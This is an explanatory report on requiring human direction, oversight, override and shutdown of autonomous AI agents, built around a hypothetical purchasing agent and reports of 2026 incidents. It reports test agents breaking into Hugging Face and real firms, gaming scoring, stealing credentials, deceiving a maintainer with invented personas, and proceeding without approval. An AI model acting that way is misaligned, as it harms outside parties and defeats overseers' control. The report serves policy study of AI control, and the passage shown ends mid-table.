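# Requiring human oversight and override of AI systems that act on their own initiative

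## What it means for an AI system to act on its own initiative

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as code, web browsers, email accounts and payment services. An agent with a browser and a payment card can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot can only return text about flights. Agents now work for hours without anyone confirming each step, and legislators, researchers and AI companies have responded by proposing ways to keep them under human control. Some proposals limit what an agent may start. Others require a person to approve serious actions, a person to watch while the agent runs, or a way to override or stop it immediately. All of these proposals depend on what it means for software to "act on its own", a phrase people use to mean several different things.

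Definitions of "agent" differ on whether a system must have goals of its own. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) defines an AI agent as any system with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. A system can meet this definition without having an agenda of its own. Older computer science definitions, which Kolt quotes, are stricter. One describes an agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a standard textbook, agents are expected to "create and pursue goals".

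### From a goal to an action

A hypothetical manufacturer will serve as the example from here on. Its purchasing manager tells an AI agent to "cut our supply costs". The agent can read the company's contracts, email its suppliers and place orders. Companies have already tried similar arrangements. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, where it chose the stock, set the prices and lost money.

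Such an agent is built around a language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, supplies planning, memory and the use of tools, in Kolt's account. The software gives the model the manager's instruction and a description of the tools. The model writes a plan that breaks the goal into sub-tasks, such as listing the contracts, finding the most expensive items, asking for quotes, comparing them and ordering. Then it writes a tool call, a short structured request such as one to open the steel contract. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next call. This continues until the model signals that the job is done or something interrupts it. Storage outside the model holds notes and documents for later steps, and some agents start other agents and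 hand them sub-tasks.

The manager's instruction was only four words long, so the agent must decide much that she did not. It has to determine whether freight counts as a supply cost and whether a saving this quarter is worth a higher price next year. It also chooses which contracts to go after first, what to write to the suppliers, what to do when one refuses, whether to ask the manager a question, and when to stop. Kolt makes the same point with an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform. That instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, what unstated limits apply, or how often it should seek the user's consent. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system given an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective omits to an extreme. The manager's instruction omits on-time delivery of parts, which she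 cares about.

### Three things that "autonomous" can mean

Most of the choices above are trivial, and a human buyer would make them without asking. Distinguishing three situations helps identify the choices that matter.

In unaided execution, the agent carries out its assigned task without help, using steps the task plainly calls for. With an unrequested means, the agent pursues the assigned goal in a way nobody asked for. With a new goal, the agent starts to pursue something nobody assigned.

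In this report, autonomous initiative means any goal, task or consequential step that an AI system begins without a person having asked for it or approved it. Carrying out an assigned task without help does not count, however long it takes. A new goal always counts, while an unrequested step toward an assigned goal counts only if it is consequential. For example, a purchasing agent that sorts contracts by date without being asked is not acting on its own initiative in this sense, but one that cancels a contract is.

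| Action | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every contract and ranks the items by cost | Unaided execution | Nobody could follow the instruction without doing this |
| Asks current suppliers for lower prices | Unaided execution | The obvious way to do the job, and the reason the agent has email |
| Tells a supplier that a rival has quoted less, when no rival has | Unrequested means | It serves the saving, but nobody asked for or approved a bluff |
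| Cancels a long-standing contract and orders a year's parts from a cheaper, untried firm | Unrequested means | It serves the saving, but commits the company to a change that is hard to undo |
| Shifts orders to suppliers with lower carbon emissions, at no saving | New goal | Nobody asked the agent to cut emissions |

The classification depends on the instruction. If the manager had written "find cheaper suppliers and switch to them", the change of supplier would have been unaided execution. The classification does not rank the actions from good to bad. The company might welcome lower emissions, and the bluff is dishonest even though it serves the goal the manager set. Real systems have also used unrequested means in tests. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to a task.

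It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent is using an unrequested means or pursuing a new goal. If the agent starts buying more steel than the factory needs, it may be doing so to get a volume discount, which is a means, or to speculate on the price of steel, which is a new goal. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would stop buying if the purchases no longer lowered supply costs. Philosophers who write about human control of machines use a test of this form. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason only if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. The log of steel orders would look the same in both cases, so an observer would have to change the circumstances to find out which it was.

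### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment to the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement. Each level is named for the user's role. To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues take one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five with the same model and tools.

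1. Operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and offers code completions, but executes nothing until the user calls on it or approves.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the work, so that the agent might read reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
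3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take over directly.
4. Approver. The agent displays its plan for information only. It returns to the user when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login page, or when it reaches an action that needs the user's consent.
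5. Observer. The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs but cannot give input or change its course, and the only control left is an emergency off-switch.

At level 2, the purchasing manager would negotiate with some suppliers while the agent wrote to others. At level 4, the agent would contact her before signing a large order.

On the scale of Feng and colleagues, a higher level of autonomy does not require a more capable system. They give the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has very little capability but a great deal of autonomy. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. Other scales tie autonomy to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes one on which autonomy rises with general capability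 up to "fully autonomous AI", and repeats a judgement that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. That may be right if full autonomy means handling almost any job alone. But it cannot be right in general on the scale of Feng and colleagues, because a developer can build a simple level 5 agent today by leaving out every way for the user to step in.

Every level of the scale begins with a user's request, so the scale measures how much the user takes part but not whether the agent keeps to the goal. A level 3 agent can bluff a supplier between two consultations with its user, yet it ranks below a level 5 agent that only carries out its task unaided. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a purchasing agent that consults a budgeting agent at every turn would be at level 3 with no person involved.

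How much an agent does between one human decision and the next also depends on how long a task it can finish. According to company figures that the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on code for running and serving models, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. The best-known independent measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. That length has doubled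 about every four months, but METR's November 2026 update also found models weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation tried. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that such benchmarks badly overstate what agents manage in messy real work. METR (2026) also warns that a horizon of some number of hours does not make shorter tasks safe to delegate, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98%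 or more.

### Direction, oversight, override and stop

"Human control" is as vague as "autonomous", and four parts of it need separate names. Human direction means that people decide what the agent should pursue, within what limits, and when to change course. Oversight means that people watch the agent with enough understanding, time and authority to correct it. In an override, a person rejects, reverses or replaces something the agent has decided or done. A stop interrupts the running system, temporarily or permanently.

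These parts match an older description of the supervisor's job by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Baum and colleagues draw on. Sheridan divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning the task, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Planning and teaching are forms of direction, monitoring is the core of oversight, and intervening includes both override and stop. What the supervisor learns informs the next round of direction.

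Any of the four can exist without the others, and in a company different people may well hold them. Suppose the manufacturer's IT manager can cut off the agent's access at any moment but has no say in its goals. When he restores access, the agent will resume the same goal, even if he thinks it foolish. The observer at level 5 of the scale is in much the same position. Stopping the agent also does not cancel the orders it has already placed. That takes an override, which may fall to an accounts clerk who can cancel any single order but looks only at the ones suppliers complain about. The clerk has neither oversight nor a stop, so the agent may place the same order again the next morning.

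A senior buyer who reads every email the agent sends and has the authority to correct its instructions has oversight, but she lacks override if she cannot undo an order once a supplier has accepted it. Without the authority to correct the agent, she would only be watching. The finance director who set the savings goal and then left for a fortnight has direction, but neither oversight nor override. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described the danger of the director's position in 1960, in a passage that Kolt quotes. He wrote that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

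Three further phrases describe a person's role while the agent is running. A person in the loop approves each decision, as when the agent drafts an order and waits for the manager to agree. A person on the loop watches and may intervene, as the manager would if the agent sent orders without waiting for her and she followed them on a screen. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the agent's action takes effect. An approver at level 4 of the scale is in the loop for some actions and out of it for the rest.

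None of these positions determines who directs the agent. A clerk who signs off every order is in the loop but may have no influence on the agent's goals, while a manager who is out of the loop during the working day may have written every rule the agent follows. Baum and colleagues note that recent work describes people who set the goals and constraints in advance, as this manager does, as "over the loop". They illustrate the need for this role with an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved each reply, she would lose the time she hoped to save, but a periodic look at the overall pattern would not catch a problem such as a breach of confidence in a single letter. They propose that she write down beforehand the rules the agent must follow and when it must hand a matter back to her, and that she revise both after inspecting what it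 did.

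## The case for requiring human control, and the objections

People who want the law to require human control of AI agents make two arguments. The argument from harm is that agents will do damage a person could have prevented. The argument from legitimacy is that the people affected by a decision are entitled to have accountable people choose its aims, even where a machine would choose well. The argument from harm depends far more on facts than the argument from legitimacy does, and some of those facts can be checked against a series of incidents in the summer of 2026.

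### The argument from harm

1. AI agents sometimes take consequential steps that nobody asked for.
2. Nobody can undo some of these steps, and the damage comes before repairs, fines or lawsuits can begin.
3. A person with the power to refuse or stop the agent would prevent enough of the damage to matter.
4. Companies in competition with one another will provide too little of this control unless someone makes them.
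5. So the law should require it.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent cancels the company's contract with its steel supplier at two in the morning because an untried firm has quoted less. By nine, the old supplier has promised the steel to another customer, and a lawsuit won't restart the production line that week. The purchasing manager would have refused, but the agent didn't ask her. The firm that sold it had left out the approval step after losing a sale to a rival whose product looked faster in the demonstration. If every seller had to include the step, none would lose sales to rivals that left it out.

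The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the benefits of requiring human control outweigh its burdens and that no less burdensome measure would work better. If either part is false, the requirement could prevent harm that companies would otherwise allow and still be a bad law. Most objections to mandatory control dispute this premise.

### Steps that nobody asked for

The largest of the 2026 incidents began as a test in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without the full safeguards of its public products to see what the models could do. It intended the agents to work offline and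 separately.

Instead, agents left one another messages on an improvised board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

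Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to fool the scoring program. METR sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. For about 60 of them, the main reason was to learn how the scoring worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never installed, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

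Breaking into another company was an unrequested and plainly consequential means to an assigned goal. Some agents went further and stopped working on their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group, which is closer to adopting a new goal. The agents' reasoning often described the attack as out of scope, so it was not a misunderstanding about what the task allowed. One agent continued because "task impossible, peers doing it", while a few refused to take part. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so. These counts are approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

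OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Across six of them, the model gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to the prompt, Claude was inside a simulation with no internet access. It actually had access because Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the test environment had misunderstood each other.

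The three models involved behaved differently when they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In all four of its runs, its reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded, wrongly, that the internet it had reached was part of the simulation.
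- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This seems fair for most of the activity, since a security tester hired to attack a mock company, who believes there is no way out of the mock network, has little reason to suspect that a target is real. The description fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because the model continued despite having evidence that the target was real.

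In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes running a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving the internet open and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it and, when challenged, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

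The instructions in that exercise were incomplete. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks to attack and listed several systems as out of bounds, but AISI concedes that it never told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for certain purposes. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look unsolvable by permitted means. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

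AISI has also tested for this behaviour in full simulation, where no real person could be affected. It found that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, took malicious steps up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the internet was within the scope of the exercise. These included supply-chain attacks on providers of open-source software. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, adds that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without human approval.

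Such tests may not show how agents behave in ordinary use. The software developer Simon Willison found AISI's results "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had allowed the agents onto the internet and turned the filters off. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. In simulated office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging safety research.

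None of this shows that ordinary agents stay within bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. METR has listed 44 incidents in which the big developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents in ordinary deployments also take steps nobody requested, though the known ones are often trivial. When the Wall Street Journal let Claude run a vending machine at its headquarters, the agent gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

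The first premise is only that agents "sometimes" do this, and the evidence firmly supports it. The rates range from 6 in 141,006 to about one in five, depending on the model, the task and the safeguards, and all come from security tests. They can't be used to estimate how often the manufacturer's agent will cancel a contract.

### Whether remedies can keep up

The second premise has two parts, and the record supports one better than the other. Copying a secret cannot be undone. OpenAI's agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face, and some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, where anyone might have read it. But most of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, and the registry's own security systems removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour. The record of 2026 includes intrusions and near misses but no catastrophe.

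On timing, the evidence is much stronger.

| Case | First known action against outsiders | When the organisation running the test found out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 July (Hugging Face's own servers from 11 July) | 20 July | Many agents stopped at once on 12 July, probably because of an outside process; Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | 24 July | One model stopped itself; the registry removed the malicious package |
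| AISI's 122 runs | 25 July | 28 July | Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert |

In two of the three cases, the people responsible for the agents learned of the harm after it was over. Legal remedies are slower still, and a victim can't sue over harm it hasn't detected. Anthropic was able to reach two of its three affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In many of the tasks that businesses now hand to agents, stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done, even when no hacking is involved. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent a minute later does not recall the payment. Customer records that an agent has rewritten also stay changed after it is stopped.

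### Whether a person would have stopped it

AISI's experience is good evidence for the third premise. The software maintainer who rejected the malicious code and the staff who ended all the runs within an hour were people with the power to intervene. But AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow, because it depended on human vigilance with no technical barrier as a backup.

OpenAI's experience is much less encouraging. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May, and by late May an internal team had seen one of them do so. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using their message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. Security staff rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response did not understand what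 the board was, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had received an alert, people had traced it to its source, and the company could have ended the run. A law requiring an off switch would have changed nothing that day, because OpenAI already had one. It lacked a rule about when to use it. Under a rule the company has since adopted, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This reverses the burden of proof, since staff now need a reason to let an agent continue.

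OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring software, which reads the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, is right, people could have stopped the agents in time, but only with automated monitoring.

The simulated tests of Astra showed another way a power to refuse can fail. If an agent can ask for permission, get no answer and proceed anyway, the person it asked has no control over it. The third premise therefore holds only for a person who has the relevant information, a duty to act on it, and software that enforces the answer. There is also a good deal of evidence that people who supervise automated systems miss errors even when they are looking for them.

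### Whether companies would provide it anyway

Economists would call the fourth premise a claim about externalities, meaning harms that fall on someone other than the party who causes them. When OpenAI ran its tests without full monitoring, it got the results sooner, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in. By contrast, a manufacturer whose agent cancels the company's steel contract bears most of the loss itself, so it will pay for an approval step that prevents a repeat. The market would probably supply reasonable control where an agent's mistakes hurt its buyer, and too little where they hurt strangers.

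The incidents fit this fairly well. In July, OpenAI already had the monitoring software and was using it on most of the coding work that agents did inside the company, but had not switched it on for the tests that reached Hugging Face.

But competition can't be the full explanation, because AISI, a government institute with no commercial rivals, also had no real-time monitoring designed for its agents. Its staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A requirement to keep people in control would have to address habit as well as commercial pressure, and apply to public bodies too.

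After the incidents, companies also did much that no law required. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as significant cost. An opponent of regulation can fairly cite this as proof that firms respond to danger. But both companies acted after outsiders had suffered the damage, and each decided for itself when to resume.

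They also controlled much of what the public learned. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate but asked them to look only at a single week in July (Fortune, 2026). The agreement did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked or how good its own investigation was, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR stands by its findings but admits it was aware, while editing them, that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which relies heavily on standards and codes that industry helps to write. They argue that this could dilute the limits on agents.

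Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is providing enough control if they can examine an incident only when the company agrees. This is perhaps the best support for the fourth premise, and it supports compulsory reporting at least as much as compulsory switches.

### The argument from legitimacy

If agents became so reliable that the first premise of the argument from harm was false, that argument would fail, but some people would still object to letting machines decide what a company, a hospital or a city should aim for. They argue that people who must bear the consequences of a decision are entitled to have its aims chosen by someone who answers to them. Answering to them includes the possibility of losing office, paying damages or facing punishment, as well as giving reasons. An AI system has no office, money or liberty to lose, so on this view it cannot choose those aims.

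Suppose a city gives an agent its road repair budget and asks it to "spend this well". The agent correctly works out that most residents will be better off if the city lets one old bridge decay and closes it in ten years. The people who live across the river can still complain that nobody they could question or vote out made the choice. If the council had chosen the same plan, they would still lose the bridge, but they could campaign against the councillors at the next election.

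In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents twice decided what was permitted without authority from any person. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had asked only for an attack on the test target. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. In the other case, an agent proposed writing to a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the group for consent, another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the message was never sent. The second exchange ended well by the argument from harm, but by the argument from legitimacy it was as defective as the first, because the researcher's protection depended on a program that no person had put in charge.

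The two arguments also support different requirements. The argument from harm supports a way to stop the system and an approval step wherever the risk is high enough, but anyone or anything may set the goals as long as the results are safe. The argument from legitimacy requires people to direct the system's goals. Councillors who chose the city's priorities and can change them would meet this requirement without approving any repairs, but a clerk who signs off every repair without any influence over the priorities would not. The argument applies equally when users gradually stop setting goals, even if no incident occurs.

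One reply is that people already submit to decisions that nobody makes. Many pensions rise each year by a formula, and nobody calls this a usurpation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a legislature chose the formula, can explain it and can repeal it. No comparable body chose the aims that an agent selects for itself when told to "spend this well". If the council published, debated and adopted the agent's priorities, the comparison would be much closer and the objection much weaker.

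An objection that is harder to answer is that human control does not by itself make anyone answerable to the people affected. A manufacturer's suppliers did not elect its purchasing manager and cannot remove her. If she tells an AI agent to demand harsher terms from them, the fact that a person chose the aim does not help them. The argument for human control therefore applies fully to governments, whose power is supposed to come from the people they govern. It is weaker for private firms, where it supports human direction only alongside contracts, courts and regulators that can hold the human to account.

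Requiring human control can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A patient may well prefer a better diagnosis from an AI system to a worse one from a doctor who can be held accountable. Defenders can reply that a diagnosis is a means, and that the patient still chooses the end, which is to get well. That reply works for medicine but not for budgets, where every choice of means leaves less money for someone's goals.

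### What opponents say

The dispute over control became very public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a deliberate slowdown in frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. According to The Indian Express (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google agreed with him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the investor David Sacks rejected his proposal for collective action. A slowdown differs from a duty to keep agents under human control, and someone could consistently reject the first, as Huang and Sacks did, and still want an off switch on every agent. But both measures make developers and users wait, and critics of either can object to the delay.

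An agent is useful largely because it works faster than a person, and requiring a person to check everything removes that advantage. The agents on the message board sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. In a commentary on Mondaq, a writer who used to advise companies to keep a human in the loop and a kill switch now considers this impossible for the agents that need it most, because people can't follow what the fastest and most complex ones are doing.

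The author instead recommends having machines watch the agents and people act on the warnings, which is still a form of human control and is also what OpenAI says it is building. Supporters of control can add that nobody needs to approve every step. The manager in the example wanted to be asked about one cancelled contract, and answering would have taken her a minute. Ted Lieu, the congressman who co-sponsored a shutdown bill after the Hugging Face incident, compares the requirement to crash tests for cars and argues that it would not slow innovation, according to SC Media. If he means it would cause no delay at all, he is too optimistic, as OpenAI's account of its own pause shows. Requiring approval for only a few actions keeps the delay small, but it becomes very large when most actions need approval.

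**Bad interventions.** People can also make things worse by stepping in. The Mondaq commentary lists the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the accident at Three Mile Island among cases where control technology arrived too late, but human intervention also did harm in both. The pilots stalled the aircraft after its autopilot disconnected, and the nuclear plant's operators cut back its emergency cooling water. OpenAI's response of 5 July was a milder failure of this sort. The rebuild wiped the message board before the people in charge understood it, which removed the most visible sign of trouble and left the cause in place.

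These cases show the danger of intervening without understanding the situation, but they don't show that people should be unable to intervene. At AISI, someone intervened with good results. Requiring a working override also doesn't oblige anyone to use it at every alarm. The objection is strong against laws that require only that a person be present. Gulf News proposes independent tests of whether staff can identify a problem, contain it and restore the service safely, which would at least identify operators who are likely to do damage.

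**Wrongful stops.** A stop can do harm even when the person who orders it acts sensibly on a false alarm. According to the Indian Express, power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that abruptly halting the AI in them could disrupt daily life. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, *H* is the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* is the damage done by stopping. On 27 June, *C* was an interrupted test and *H* turned out to be a break-in at another company, so even a small *p* would have justified a stop. For an agent that balances the load on a power grid, *C* might be as large as *H*, and a nervous operator could cause the blackout that the switch was meant to prevent.

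The damage a false alarm could do is a good reason to prepare a safe state, and to let operators slow an agent down or cut off one of its powers without halting everything. It doesn't justify having no way to stop an agent, because an agent that nobody can safely halt is dangerous whenever the alarm is real. The 2026 incidents don't help much in estimating how often false alarms would do damage, since they all happened in tests and no hospital or power station depended on the agents.

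One objection is that whoever controls an AI system's off switch could misuse it. The Indian Express asks who should control the switch and under what circumstances, and warns that hackers might capture it. The worry is modest for a single company's agent, because the manufacturer already decides whether to run its own software. It becomes serious when one switch controls a model that thousands of companies depend on. A government could use that switch to punish a firm or silence a service, and so could an intruder who gained control of it.

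The usual reply is that this power already exists. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off any customer today, mostly on its own terms, and a law could at least state the grounds, require a record and allow an appeal. That is reasonable, but a state with the same power is a bigger danger than a supplier, because the people under it can't go elsewhere. By the argument from legitimacy, whoever can shut an agent down must also answer to somebody. This favours splitting the authority, so that an operator can stop an agent at once but nobody can keep it off for long without giving reasons to a court or another independent body.

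**Access.** Garrett Gross, a security executive at Portnox, argues in SC Media that a kill switch comes too late, because "the model has already acted" by the time anyone uses it. He blames every major incident on an agent having more access than anyone intended, which people discovered only after the agent had used it. He would give every agent its own identity, check each request as the agent makes it, and withdraw access automatically when its behaviour changes. Portnox sells access controls, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic's and AISI's cases support it. Claude could not have broken into three organisations without an internet connection it was never supposed to have, and AISI's list of lessons begins with tighter limits on internet access.

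The Hugging Face case fits Gross's argument less well. OpenAI had isolated its agents and restricted their connections, but the agents got past the restrictions. After that, the only remaining protections are someone who notices and a way to stop the agents. OpenAI's technical report concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Gross calls a shutdown law "a reasonable insurance policy" for the worst case, so he and its supporters differ mainly over which protection deserves the most money and attention. If the goal is to prevent harm at the lowest cost, he is probably right that limits on access should come first. They work before the damage happens, they don't depend on a tired person's judgement at night, and they make a later shutdown easier because there is less to stop. They are also a form of human direction, since somebody has to decide in advance what the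 agent may access.

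## Limits and approvals set before an agent acts

Before an agent starts work, people can decide what it may access, state its purpose, cap its spending and list the actions that need a person's approval. The purchasing manager who typed "cut our supply costs" specified none of these, so the agent had to guess them.

### Owner, purpose, identity and access

A careful company would start by naming one person who answers for the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave this advice in May 2026. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it said a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it receives, the safeguards around it and the consequences. Organisations should define these roles before they connect the agent to real systems. In the text reprinted by New Business, the NCSC also calls for the responsible people to be "empowered and incentivised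 to intervene". Incentives matter because a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's savings may have the power to stop the agent but a financial reason to let it run.

The owner then writes down the purpose. For the manufacturer it might read: "Reduce what we pay for steel and fasteners over the next twelve months, freight included. On-time delivery comes before savings. Tell suppliers nothing false." This makes clear that freight counts, ranks two aims that will conflict, and rules out the bluff about a rival's quote. The ranking matters most. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which might disable security updates because they require a restart.

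The agent needs its own account. If it logs in as the manager, it can do everything she can do, its orders look like hers in the records, and the IT manager can't cut it off without locking her out too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, recommend credentials that cover a stated scope, expire after a set time and can't pass from one agent to another. This is harder when an agent creates short-lived helpers, because each helper needs credentials that stop working when it shuts down.

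An agent's account should give it access only to what its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. A purchasing agent, for example, needs to read contracts, write to suppliers and prepare orders, but not to release payments or change a supplier's bank details. Gulf News similarly distinguishes permission to review invoices from permission to pay them.

The five countries' guidance describes a hypothetical company that ignores this rule. The company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, because the records show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

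The company gave too much access and never reviewed it. Software that checks permission at every request, instead of once at start-up, helps with the second mistake. Bengio and colleagues want permissions to change as the task does, so an agent could not place an order while it was still comparing quotes.

Under least privilege, an agent that finds halfway through a task that it needs the freight invoices must stop and ask for access. The quickest way to end such interruptions is to give it access to everything. In its advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, Huawei Cloud warns companies "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time" (quoted by Bengio and colleagues).

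The manufacturer can also cap the agent's spending, operating time and scope. It might let the agent order only steel and fasteners, and have the agent's credentials expire on 31 December unless the manager renews them. It can limit how many emails and orders the agent sends in an hour, so that a fault does less damage before anyone notices.

### A rule table for the purchasing agent

Some actions within those limits still deserve a person's decision. The manufacturer can pick them out by asking how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo. It might settle on these rules:

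| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read contracts, ask for quotes | Passes |
| Order under $500 from an existing supplier | Passes |
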